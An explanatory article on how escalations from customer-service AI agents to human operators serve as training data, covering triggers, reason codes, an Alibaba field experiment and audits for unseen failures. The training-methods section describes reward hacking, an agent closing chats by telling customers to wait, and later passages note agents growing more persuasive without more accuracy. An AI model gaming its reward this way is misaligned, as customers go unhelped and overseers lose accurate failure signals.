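# Escalations to humans as training data for customer-service AI agents

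## How a customer-service AI agent passes a conversation to a human

Many companies use an AI agent to answer customers by chat, email or telephone. The agent is a program built around a large language model that reads the customer's message, looks up rules and account data, and replies. "Agent" here always means this program. An operator is a person, either an employee or a contractor, who takes over the agent's conversations or supervises them. An escalation, which the industry also calls a hand-off or transfer, is the passing of a conversation from the agent to an operator.

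Every escalation leaves a record of a conversation the agent did not finish and, usually, the replies a person used to finish it. Companies use these records to improve the agent by turning them into labels, example answers, corrections to documents and rewards for training. The quality of that material depends on why the conversation was escalated and what the software stored about it.

### A late refund

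In an invented example, Marta returned boots to an online shoe shop three weeks ago and has not got her money back. She opens the shop's chat and types, "Where is my refund?"

Other software assembles the language model's input before the model generates any output. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes this input at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. It includes standing instructions on role, tone and legal limits, and "routines", which are the operators' written procedures rewritten as ordered steps for the agent. The rest consists of ready-made phrasings, a description of each tool and a scratchpad of facts gathered so far.

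The agent then searches the knowledge base, the documents that supply the rules and facts for its answers. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed support system that runs three searches at once over a list of frequent questions, one by matching words and two by matching meaning. An entry at rank r in one search earns w/(40 + r) points, where w is the weight of that search. The software adds up the points, keeps the best 50 entries, and passes them to a second model that sorts them again. The language model then picks one from the sorted list. Each stage can fail separately. On 309 test questions, the right entry was among the 50 in 97% of cases but at the top of the sorted list in only 56%. The language model picked the right entry 81% of the time.

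For Marta, the search returns the refunds page, where the shop promises to return money to the original card within ten working days of the parcel's arrival. The page doesn't show the status of her own refund, so the agent also calls tools, small programs that fetch data or carry out an action. Nubank's agent for late bank cards has three tools, which fetch the customer's profile, check the delivery and order a replacement card. The shop's order tool shows that the boots arrived nineteen days ago and that the refund went out the day after to a card ending in 4417.

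At each turn the agent now has three options, which Wu and colleagues call answer, clarify and human handoff. Marta has two recent returns, so the agent asks which one she means. When she says the boots, it answers that the shop has sent the refund to card 4417 and suggests she check her statement. "That card was closed in January," she writes, "and this is the second time I've asked." No routine covers a refund to a closed card, and the agent has no tool for sending the money elsewhere, so it escalates to a human.

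The operator, Tomás, receives the conversation with a short summary at the top. In the helpdesk of Intercom, the software company that sells the Fin agent, this summary is an internal note that the customer never sees, according to Intercom's *Fin Agent API*. Tomás opens the shop's payments system in another window, finds that the bank returned the refund, and sends it to Marta's new card. "So sorry! I've sent it again, you'll have it by Friday," he writes. He closes the case under "refund delay", and Marta gives him four stars out of five.

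### What sets off an escalation

The agent itself transferred Marta's conversation to a human. Nubank's agent does this when a case falls outside its routines, when it cannot fetch the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its next reply.

With a fixed rule, the model does not make that choice. Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* gives examples of rules a company might set up, such as handing over when the order total exceeds a certain value, when the customer is on the VIP list, or when the issue is a bug. When a rule matches, Fin does not try to answer the question, so the record contains no answer from Fin to compare with the operator's reply. Companies can also write guidance in ordinary language ("if the customer mentions a competitor's name, escalate"), which the model has to interpret. In Wu and colleagues' system, the language model can signal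 that a customer may need a person, but ordinary program code makes the decision. That code tracks earlier requests for a hand-off and the number of clarifying questions.

A separate monitoring program may also trigger the hand-off. At the British bank NatWest, an agent sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments while a separate language model checks the same conversation for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests built on set trigger phrases, this monitor found more than 90% of the cases that called for a hand-off, and more than 90% of its alarms were correct. The monitor can then direct the customer to a specialist team's telephone line, in which case the chat transcript does not include the rest of the case.

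Fin escalates at once when a customer clearly asks for a person. It offers a transfer first if the customer only types "agent", asks for a person right after Fin introduces itself, or repeats a point across three turns. If the customer gives another such cue right after the offer, Fin transfers the conversation without further questions.

Finally, a supervisor can take over a conversation without being asked. Intercom logs this as "Teammate took over" and counts it as an escalation. Fin can also show an operator its draft when its confidence falls below a threshold, then wait for a correction or approval. Intercom doesn't count this as an escalation because the conversation stays with Fin. Escalation records may therefore leave out conversations in which a person supplied the decisive fact.

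The stored trigger marks the moment of transfer, but the trouble may have started well before it. For *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) had experts read 7,500 shopping chats from the Chinese marketplace Taobao and mark each message at which a person ought to take over. The experts looked for requests for a human, unsatisfactory answers, negative emotion and repetition. In one chat about a buy-two-get-one-free offer, they marked the seventh message, a long and irrelevant answer from the agent, and the ninth, in which the customer did not understand how to place an order. The customer did not ask "Is any human here?" until the twelfth message, so a log of that chat would show a customer request there. Transferring the chat at message seven would have spared the customer some annoyance but taken more of the operators' time, a trade-off that Liu and colleagues include in their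 scoring.

### What the record holds

For Marta, a reasonably complete record would look like this.

| Item | In Marta's case |
|---|---|
| Transcript | All messages with their times, from her question to Tomás's last line |
| Tool results | Boots arrived; refund sent to card 4417 |
| Trigger | The agent's own choice: no routine for a closed card |
| Reason code | "Refund delay", from a menu on Tomás's screen |
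| Operator's reply | "So sorry! I've sent it again, you'll have it by Friday." |
| Rating | Four stars out of five |
| Repeat contact | One earlier chat about the same refund, a week before; none in the fortnight after |

A reason code is a short category that the software or the operator attaches to the case. Some codes, such as "Refund delay", describe the customer's problem, while Fin's automatic codes, such as "Guidance applied" or "Escalation rule applied", describe the mechanism behind the escalation. Declan Ivory, a vice-president at Intercom, writes that a company can use the automatic codes to tell whether a jump in escalations comes from a rule its staff wrote or from the agent's judgment. He also suggests that operators flag whether each case really needed a person, which automatic codes can't show.

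Some companies keep much more. Nubank logs the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call, with sensitive fields masked. Wu and colleagues' system stores the customer intent it inferred, the rules that matched, the search scores and the reasons for the final decision. These records are enough to trace a wrong answer to the search, the sorting or the final decision.

The record usually lacks the operator's side of the work. Tomás solved the case by reading a line in the payments system that doesn't appear in the chat log. Someone who later reads the transcript sees that the agent said the refund had gone out and that an operator sent it again, but not how he knew he should. Wu and colleagues close part of this gap by changing the operator's screen. Beside the conversation and the agent's attempted reply, it shows up to 50 knowledge-base entries and any matching rules, and the operator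 marks the entry that would have solved the problem. This records which document was relevant, but it would not have recorded the bounced payment.

The records of one case may also be stored in different places. When a company uses Fin through Intercom's API, an escalation by default closes the agent's conversation and opens a new one for the operator, so anyone who wants to compare the agent's failed attempt with the human's answer has to join the two. NatWest's researchers faced a larger version of this problem, because they had no labelled chat logs and had to link old case files to transcripts of phone calls.

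### The measures and the training methods

The automation rate is the share of conversations that close without an operator. Companies also call it the containment, deflection or self-service rate. If 620 of 1,000 conversations close that way, the rate is 62%. The escalation rate is the share that the agent passes to an operator. Here it would be 38% if the agent passed on all the other conversations.

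Marta's earlier chat was one of the 620. A week before Tomás helped her, she had asked the same question, and the agent told her that refunds take up to ten working days. She closed the window. The bank had already bounced the payment, so this was an unseen failure, meaning a conversation that the agent handled badly and that closed without an escalation. The failure showed up later as a repeat contact, which is when the same customer returns about the same problem within a set time, often a week or two.

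Companies use A/B tests to find out whether a change to the agent helps. An A/B test randomly assigns customers or conversations to two versions and compares the results. Nubank did this with its card-delivery agent. The first version could only search the knowledge base and transfer the customer. Later versions could also track the card and order a new one. The self-service rate rose by 29 percentage points, and a satisfaction score from a survey straight after the conversation rose by 37 points. Gupta and colleagues track both measures because a company can raise satisfaction with the agent just by sending every difficult or angry customer to an operator.

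Developers often change an agent by giving it a better document or a new tool. They can also train its language model further, and there are three common ways to do this.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. The model receives Marta's conversation up to her message about the closed card, and training makes each word of Tomás's reply more probable given everything before it. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same conversation, one marked as better. For Marta, "I'll pass this to a colleague who can redirect the payment" might be the better answer and "please check your statement again" the worse. Wu and colleagues form such pairs from operators' corrections, with the knowledge-base entry the operator picked as the preferred choice and the agent's wrong pick as the rejected one.

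In reinforcement learning, the model tries many replies, perhaps with simulated customers, without being given the right answer. Training shifts it towards the replies that score a higher reward, such as one point for each refund that arrives. If the point is instead given for every conversation that closes without an operator, the agent can earn it by politely telling Marta to wait another ten days. Earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want is called reward hacking.

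Some systems add a critic, a second model that estimates how likely the agent's proposed action is to be correct. If the critic estimates a 30% chance that the reply "your refund is on its way" is correct, the software could hold the reply back and pass the conversation to a human.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were using human takeovers as data before large language models existed. *Learning to Predict Problematic Situations in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde and colleagues, 2000) used recordings from How May I Help You, a telephone system that AT&T was testing on live callers. It sorted requests into fourteen tasks, such as placing a collect call or crediting a misdialled number, plus a category for everything that had to go to a person. An operator monitored each call, with no instruction except to take over if they perceived a problem. In one call, the customer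 read out a card number and PIN together, the system misheard and asked for the number again, and the operator took over.

The researchers counted a call as problematic if the caller hung up, the operator took over, or the system completed a task that the caller had not asked for. About 36% of the 4,774 calls were problematic. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*, a fuller paper published in 2002 and reposted later as Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues (2011), used a slightly different set of 4,692 calls, about 33% of them problematic. A learning program derived if-then rules for spotting trouble early from data that the system logged automatically, such as how long the caller spoke and the system's confidence in the task it had identified. After two exchanges, the rules were right for 79.2% of test calls, compared with 67.1% for guessing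 "no problem" every time.

In the test calls, the rules caught 59% of the takeovers and 64% of the hang-ups, but only 32% of the calls in which the system had completed the wrong task, partly because training had included few such calls. With equal numbers of wrong-task and successful calls, the rules caught 79% of the wrong-task calls but also raised a false alarm on 39% of the successful ones.

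The researchers acknowledged that their labels were "inherently noisy". The log recorded operator takeovers but not the reasons for them. A cautious operator would take over calls that a more patient one let continue, and a caller might hang up because a child had started crying.

AT&T's predictor learned from the fact that a person had stepped in, but didn't use what the person then said. Rajendran, Ganhotra and Polymenakos (2019) built a system that did, with the aim of completing users' tasks with as little human help as possible. It passed a dialogue to a human when it met user behaviour it had not seen in training, then learned from the human's response. They tested it on simulated restaurant bookings, where the correct response is known in advance, which makes the process look cleaner than it is with human agents in a real shop.

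Escalated conversations are still appealing as training data because they come from real customers and include problems that nobody thought to test, such as a closed card. NatWest, which lacked such chats, had to build simulated customers from about 3,000 telephone cases. Escalations also contain a high share of hard cases, and more easy questions would teach the agent little, though an escalation doesn't always mean the agent failed. They also include a human answer. Nubank had three analysts judge each example and explain their decisions to create labels for testing its card-delivery agent, whereas in an escalated case an operator has already replied to the customer by the time the case closes.

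## What an escalation says about the agent's performance

An escalation doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. Marta's agent was right to pass her to Tomás. Its mistake came a week earlier, in the chat that closed without an escalation. Anyone who trains an agent on escalations has to find out why each one happened, because the right correction depends on the cause, and some escalations need no correction.

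### Causes and corrections

The shoe shop could see escalations for at least seven reasons.

| Cause | Example | Does it count against the agent? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | No page covers refunds to closed cards | No, if the agent escalated instead of guessing | Write or correct the page |
| Missing tool or permission | The agent can't send money to a new card | No | Add the tool, or reserve the task for operators |
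| Model error | The agent reads out the status of the wrong return | Yes | Train on a corrected reply, or improve the instructions |
| A rule that demands a human | Large refunds go to an operator | No | Keep it as an example of a correct transfer; review the rule |
| The customer wants a person from the start | "Operator, please" as the first message | No, because the agent hasn't answered anything yet | Nothing in the agent's answers |
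| Frustration | "You've told me to wait three times" | Often | Find the earlier message where the trouble began |
| A cautious supervisor | An operator takes over before the agent replies | Unknown | Compare the agent's planned reply with the operator's |

Missing knowledge and missing tools are gaps in what the company has given the agent. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines to answer records its reason, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. Many such records may point to an incomplete knowledge base, a missing tool or an unclear policy, problems that more model training would not fix.

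A transcript often doesn't show whether a page is missing or out of date. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) tested an Amazon system that reads records of failed conversations and proposes fixes. They used 60 synthetic failures of general business agents, not customer support cases. The system chose correctly between writing a new entry and updating an old one in 33% of cases when it had only the record, and in 83% when it could also open the source files.

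An escalation required by a rule reveals little about the agent's ability. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a guide to the reports in its agent-building software, calls such escalations "system intended". For example, a customer may want to transfer more than $25,000, which is over the company's limit. The guide calls other escalations "system unintended", such as a handoff to a human after three failed attempts at a task. These are much stronger evidence that the agent performed poorly.

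According to Microsoft, an intended escalation needs no investigation or change. The agent isn't at fault in such a case, but the rule it followed may still need changing, because staff may have written it when the agent could do less. Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, describes a guideline that sends every question about a specific order to a human. Intercom's Fin would then transfer a customer who only wanted an order's status, even if it had a tool to look that up. Conversations subject to escalation guidelines made up 75% of Fin's traffic by September 2025, so a company's escalation rate can depend heavily on its own settings.

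Microsoft's third type of escalation, "user requested", covers both customers who ask for a person in their first message and those who ask after several useless answers. A request in the first message is no evidence about the agent's answers, but a later one probably is, and in that case the useful training example is the bad answer, not the request that followed it. Frustration can also be a response to bad answers, but the customer may instead be angry about a late parcel or a strict returns policy that the agent explained correctly.

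A supervisor's takeover is the hardest kind of escalation to interpret, because no one sees what the agent would have done next. The supervisor may have stopped a serious mistake or interrupted a conversation that was going well. If the company stores the reply the agent was about to send, a reviewer can at least judge that.

### What a single "failure" label does

In their Taobao data, Liu and colleagues labelled every message that called for a hand-off "transferable", whatever the reason. Their experts applied the label consistently, with a kappa score (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.92 for chats about clothing and 0.89 for chats about make-up. But they were judging when a person should step in, so their agreement doesn't show what the agent did wrong. About 93% of the chats contained at least one such message, so a company that read the label as "failure"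 would conclude that its agent almost never succeeds.

Suppose the shoe shop labels all 380 escalations in its 1,000 conversations as failures, although 150 of them followed a rule or came from customers who wanted a person from the start. Preference training would then treat 150 correct transfers as the worse answer. A critic would learn that large refunds predict wrong replies, when they only predict that a rule requires a transfer. The staff who maintain the knowledge base might also look for 150 missing pages that aren't needed.

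A better label records separately whether the conversation needed a person and whether the agent escalated it. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a customer-service check that does this. A language model reads the whole conversation and judges whether an escalation was warranted. It then reads only the agent's last reply and judges whether the agent escalated. The reply passes if the two answers match, so needless and missed escalations both fail. The check doesn't count giving the customer a phone number as an escalation, so it would mark NatWest's referrals to a specialist telephone line as missed escalations.

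*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) uses a related rule at Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software. An appropriate transfer can pass as long as the agent followed its instructions closely and did not claim to have done things it hadn't.

### The Alibaba experiment

A field experiment at Alibaba shows how much the types of escalation can differ. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 operators on the company's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. For the first two weeks, the operators handled every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 operators chosen at random by Alibaba also supervised an agent, while the other 345 continued as before.

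The agent was a 2024 system that took only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the sample. Each of its chats had a supervisor who could take over at any point. Two monitoring programs could also force an escalation. One checked for frustration or doubts about who or what was answering, and the other checked for requests that had moved outside the agent's scope. Wang and colleagues call escalations from the second program "technical", although they can occur when nothing has broken and the agent has given no wrong answer.

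The random assignment supports firm conclusions about the agent's overall effect. Chats that qualified for the agent became about 15% shorter, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The main analysis showed no clear change in repeat contact within seven days, but an hour-by-hour version showed a rise of 2.5 percentage points. The supervising operators' other chats became slightly shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher. These operators switched away from their other chats less often, apparently because the agent had taken some of their work. Across all chats, duration fell by about 3%, and neither ratings nor repeat contact changed clearly.

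To compare types of escalation, the researchers paired each of 11,069 supervised chats with a similar chat that an operator in the other group had handled alone. They matched the chats on twelve characteristics, including the kind of problem, the customer's history, the operator's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

| Type of escalation | Supervised chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
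|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Emotional | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.928 |
| Started by the supervisor | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| None | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | No clear difference | −0.858 |

Wang and colleagues report the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%, but these figures are coefficients on the logarithm of duration, multiplied by 100. The percentages in the table are the corresponding changes in duration, calculated as 100(e^b − 1)% for each coefficient b.

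Technical escalations made up 68% of escalations. They took longer than chats that a human handled throughout, but customers rated them about the same and came back about as often. In most of them, the agent had probably been given a task outside its scope and the hand-off worked. If Alibaba had labelled every escalation a failure, these cases would have dominated the training data. They would be more useful for deciding which tasks to add to the agent's scope, or for improving the software that decides which chats the agent gets.

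### Low ratings without an escalation

Customers rated chats with no escalation 0.858 points below the matched human chats. The drop was nearly as large as in emotional escalations, and it affected four times as many chats. Weighted by the number of chats, the four rating gaps add up to about −0.45, close to the −0.41 from the randomised comparison. Two-thirds of that total comes from chats that no one escalated. A company that treated "no escalation" as a sign of success would have used these chats as good examples.

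Yet the same customers came back no more often than those who had talked only to a human. The estimated difference was −0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of just under two points. Wang and colleagues infer that the agent solved problems about as well as operators did and that customers disliked its communication style. If so, the right correction would be to change the agent's tone and keep its solutions.

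The experiment did not test that explanation, because it did not vary the agent's style while keeping its solutions the same. Customers might also have given lower ratings because they were talking to a machine. The two measures cover different people, since repeat contact covers every chat but only about one customer in six left a rating. An equal rate of repeat contact also does not mean that most problems were solved. Across the whole study, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week, and some customers with unsolved problems may have given up.

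These were also chats in which neither the monitors nor the supervisor had seen any trouble, while the matched human chats included some that became difficult after a similar start. The agent's chats should therefore have been easier on average, which makes the drop in ratings more convincing and the equal rate of repeat contact less reassuring. This difference probably also accounts for part of the 48% saving in time.

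### What operators did after taking over

Emotional escalations left a weaker record of the human's work than technical ones did. After taking over, operators sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional escalations and 10.0 in technical ones. A language model also scored these messages.

| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Started by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's messages | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
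| Operator's share of all rounds in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Quality of solutions (1–3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Seeking information (1–3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Proactivity (0–1) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that operators made less effort because they thought these customers were beyond winning back. Some of the evidence for reduced effort is weaker than it first appears. The operator's share of the conversation fell partly because the agent's part was longer. Operators still took part in 5.1 rounds of messages on average, compared with 5.5 in technical escalations, and the margins of error overlap. The scoring model also had instructions to give lower marks when a short chat offered little evidence, so sending fewer messages could by itself have lowered the other scores. Pay may also have played a part, since operators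 earned a volume-based rate for these chats however they ended.

Still, the differences in messages, solutions and proactivity are all in the same direction. The scores also held up reasonably well when two research assistants checked 500 chats, with their judgments of solution quality matching the model's in 93% of cases. A company that collects operators' replies as example answers would therefore get somewhat less useful examples from emotional escalations, with fewer questions and vaguer solutions. These are also the conversations that could teach the agent most about what it should have said earlier.

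Wang and colleagues blame late intervention for the poor outcomes. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened, while technical escalations and supervisors' takeovers came much earlier. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because Alibaba randomised which operators supervised the agent, not which chats escalated or when. The matching also used only what was known at the start of a chat, so chats in which the customer later became frustrated were compared with human chats that had merely begun in a similar way. Some of those customers may have had worse problems and would have been unhappy with a human too. The drop of 0.928 points therefore combines the effects of the agent's mistakes, the delay and the difficulty of the cases.

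The results for supervisors' takeovers also suggest that timing isn't the whole explanation. Those takeovers came early, and operators then worked about as hard as after technical escalations. But ratings fell by 0.524 points, while they barely fell after technical escalations. Supervisors may have stepped in when they expected trouble, which would mean these chats were harder from the start.

Liu, Song and colleagues found a similar link between timing and satisfaction in earlier research on Taobao chats, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021). Customers tended to give lower ratings when annotators marked the need for a hand-off late in the chat. But the annotators counted negative emotion as a reason for a hand-off, so a customer who became angry late in the chat could account for both the late mark and the low rating. A better test would be to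 randomly choose, when a monitor first detects frustration, whether to transfer the chat immediately or let the agent continue.

### How accurate reason codes are

Software can sort escalations by cause only if its codes match the causes, and they match only loosely. Fin's *Escalation reporting metrics & attributes* lists 14 codes, including "User requested", "User is frustrated", "Out of scope" and "Custom tool error". None stands for a wrong answer or a missing page. All phone escalations share one code, and hand-offs from a Procedure, a multi-step task that the company sets up, get no code. Fin also clears the code when a conversation leaves the escalated state, so a company that wants to train on it later has to save a copy.

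A second field records which rule or tool triggered the transfer. This field is more useful for corrections, because staff can pull up every conversation that one rule sent to an operator and check whether the rule still makes sense.

Yarullin reports 97% accuracy for an Intercom model that predicts one of eight reasons for an escalation. The model learned from the outputs of a larger language model that previously did this job, so the 97% may mostly measure how well it reproduces the larger model's labels. The reasons, such as "angry", "request" and "guideline", also don't explain why Fin, Intercom's agent, hadn't solved the problem.

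Accuracy is lower when models have to interpret a whole call. Laskar and colleagues tested 22 models on Dialpad's business calls. When choosing a call's outcome from 30 labels, such as "issue resolved" or "transferred", the best model matched the stored label in 55.2% of 524 calls. When choosing the customer's reason for calling, also from 30 labels, the best result was 82.7% of 173 calls. There is no documentation of how the stored labels were produced, so some mismatches may be errors in the labels. Neither task involves identifying the cause of an escalation, but a model that can't reliably tell how a call ended is unlikely to be better at explaining why it was escalated.

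Missing knowledge is particularly hard to identify. In another of their tests, models read a conversation and three knowledge-base articles, then picked the article that answered the question or said that none did. In the 180 conversations where no article was relevant, the best model said so 77% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 28% of the time and otherwise chose an irrelevant article. A company that used such a model to label causes would record many missing pages as model errors, as if the agent had ignored a relevant article.

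Some of the models give a probability with each answer, so a company could accept the confident labels and send the rest to a person. This worked well for recognising what a customer wanted, where JEV, a model built for such choices, was right 79% of the time overall and 97% of the time when it was at least 90% confident. For call outcomes, however, JEV and three other leading models of this kind were that confident in only 14% to 28% of calls.

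Another approach is to check whether several models agree. *ReCast* (2026) did this outside customer support, using three language models that each identified the step at which a failed agent run first went wrong. All three agreed on 766 of 1,496 runs, and two of the three agreed on another 346. The remaining 384, about a quarter, went to manual review. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the models may make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues could measure accuracy directly because their synthetic failures had known causes. Their system found the right step 72.7% of the time.

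Even a careful human reader may not be able to tell from the transcript what caused an escalation. In a chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. An operator took over, found a service fee that the customer hadn't claimed, and refunded the difference. The agent may have failed to compare the two amounts (a model error), its procedure may not have mentioned the fee (missing knowledge), or it may not have had permission to refund the fee. Each cause needs a different fix. The operator was best placed to know the cause and could have recorded it by choosing from a short menu when closing the case.

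## Failures that never reach a human

A human operator can record why a conversation went wrong only if it reaches them. If the agent fails and the customer leaves, as Marta did after her first chat, the log shows a closed conversation, just as it would if the agent had solved the problem.

### How a failure stays out of the record

Many customers give up without saying so. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines customers who typed a question, waited for an operator and left without closing the chat. People, rather than AI agents, wrote the replies in these contact centres. Across 17 companies, between 3% and 70% of conversations may have ended this way, with an average of 22%. These figures are upper bounds, because the records look the same when a customer reads a complete answer and doesn't reply. At one American telecoms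 company, the researchers separated the two groups using a model that analysed the text of the messages. It classed 12.6% of all conversations as silent abandonments, which made up 71.3% of all abandonments. As far as the researchers know, every company counts such customers as served.

Even after an AI agent escalates, a failure may never reach a human. If the customer leaves the queue before an operator arrives, the record contains an escalation but no human answer worth learning from.

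Other customers believe a wrong answer. Suppose the shoe shop's agent tells a man that he can't return sale items, although he can. He keeps a pair of shoes that don't fit, has no reason to complain, and may give the chat five stars. Potts and Sudhof call this a "confidence trap" in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). It was among the most common types of failure in their sample of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which covered general use rather than customer support. A language model labelled 62,557 of the conversations as failures. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was plainly visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

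Part of that 79% comes from single-message conversations, which made up 63% of the total and gave users no later chance to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so this test can't show whether people would have complained.

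Some customers want a person and can't find one. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in early 2026, and 87% considered it essential for companies that use generative AI to offer a route to a human. A company that removes the "talk to a person" button will see fewer escalations without solving any more problems. Customers may also give up quickly. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which more than half said they would give an automated system three minutes before walking away. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned the poll, and respondents may have misjudged their own patience.

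Finally, the customer may try another channel. If Marta had phoned the shop after her first chat, the call might have gone into a separate system with no link to the chat. She might also have asked ChatGPT, which would leave no trace in the shop's records. In the same Gartner survey, customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as a company's own chatbot in their latest service interaction.

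### How well escalation identifies failures

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations in a month and fails in 2,500 of them.

| | Agent failed | Agent did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,300 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Closed without an operator | 1,200 | 6,800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

If the shop labels every escalation a failure, the label's precision (the share of labelled conversations that really are failures) is 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%. Its recall (the share of all failures that get the label) is 1,300 out of 2,500, or 52%. The shop would blame the agent for 700 conversations in which it did nothing wrong and count 1,200 of its failures as successes.

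Sorting out the causes of escalations, for example with better reason codes, can remove the 700 false alarms. It does nothing for the 1,200 unseen failures, and these are also likely to differ in kind from the ones that operators see. The shop's failures might divide like this:

| Kind of failure | All failures | Escalated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets stuck or repeats itself | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |
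| The agent gives a wrong answer that sounds right | 800 | 100 | 700 |
| The agent promises something that doesn't happen | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 2,500 | 1,300 | 1,200 |

Plausible wrong answers make up 32% of all failures but only 8% of the escalated ones. A critic trained on the escalated failures would get many examples of the agent being obviously stuck and few of it being confidently wrong. It might then learn to rate fluent, confident replies highly, even though those are the replies that most need checking. Collecting more escalations wouldn't help, because plausible wrong answers would still make up only 8% of them.

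Lakkaraju and colleagues described this difficulty in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample. In customer service, an operator learns what went wrong only if somebody escalates. The decision to escalate is more complicated than a judge's because the agent, a company rule, a supervisor or the customer can trigger it, for different reasons.

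Statisticians distinguish between data that are missing by chance and data that are missing for reasons connected to the outcome. If a computer fault had deleted 1,200 failures at random, the shop would have fewer examples but roughly the right mix. Here, failures go missing because a convincing wrong answer keeps the customer from asking for help. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general problem that evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve. An agent that becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate would produce fewer escalations and more unseen failures.

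Using escalations alone, the shop can only place the agent's overall failure rate somewhere between 13% and 93%. It knows of 1,300 failures, but any number of the 8,000 closed conversations could be failures too.

### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of closed conversations. Suppose reviewers check 400 of the 8,000 and find 60 failures. The estimated failure rate is 60/400, or 15%, which gives 0.15 × 8,000 = 1,200 unseen failures.

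Another sample of 400 would give a slightly different answer. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies between samples, is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.0179.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 11.5% to 18.5%. Multiplying by 8,000 gives about 920 to 1,480 unseen failures. If the shop has also confirmed the 1,300 failures among its escalations, the recall of its escalation label is between 47% and 59%. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many reviews.

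The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they recognise 90% of real failures but also flag 5% of good conversations. If f is the true failure rate, they will flag 0.90f + 0.05(1 − f) of the sample. Setting this equal to 15% gives f = 11.8%, or about 940 unseen failures instead of 1,200. The shop can estimate the two error rates by having more experienced staff recheck some of the reviews, including some that found no failure.

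Reviewers also need more than the transcript. Marta's first chat looks correct because the bounced payment appears only in the payments system. An audit of transcripts alone would find rude, confused and contradictory answers but miss many unfulfilled promises.

To find problems that even the account data don't show, the shop can offer a randomly chosen group of customers a conversation with an operator after the agent has finished. Customers with problems are probably more likely to accept, so the failure rate among those who accept would be a poor estimate for everyone. If 400 customers get the offer, 120 accept and 45 of those have an unsolved problem, the failure rate among all 400 could be anywhere from 11% to 81%, depending on how many of the 280 who declined also have one. An operator who checks the cases without waiting for customers to accept avoids this bias but will miss some problems.

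Audits matter most when the escalation rate is falling. Suppose the next month again has 10,000 conversations and 2,500 failures, but only 1,500 escalations, of which 1,000 are genuine failures.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | 20% | 15% |
| Automation rate | 80% | 85% |
| Total failures | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Failures among escalations | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Unseen failures | 1,200 | 1,500 |
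| Precision of escalation as a label | 65% | 67% |
| Recall of escalation as a label | 52% | 40% |

Of the 500 escalations that disappeared, 200 were unnecessary and 300 came from customers who needed help. The automation rate has improved and operators see 300 fewer failures, but the agent fails just as often as before. A manager who examined only the remaining escalations would see a small rise in precision.

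Repeating the 400-conversation audit might not expose the change. On average it would find about 71 failures in the second month instead of 60, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the shop would have to review more than 2,000 closed conversations in each month. A small audit can show that unseen failures are common, but finding out whether they are increasing requires a much larger one.

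### Weighting and unlabelled cases

In random audits, reviewers spend most of their time on conversations that went well. A company can find more failures by reviewing suspicious conversations more often, but it then needs to correct for the uneven sampling.

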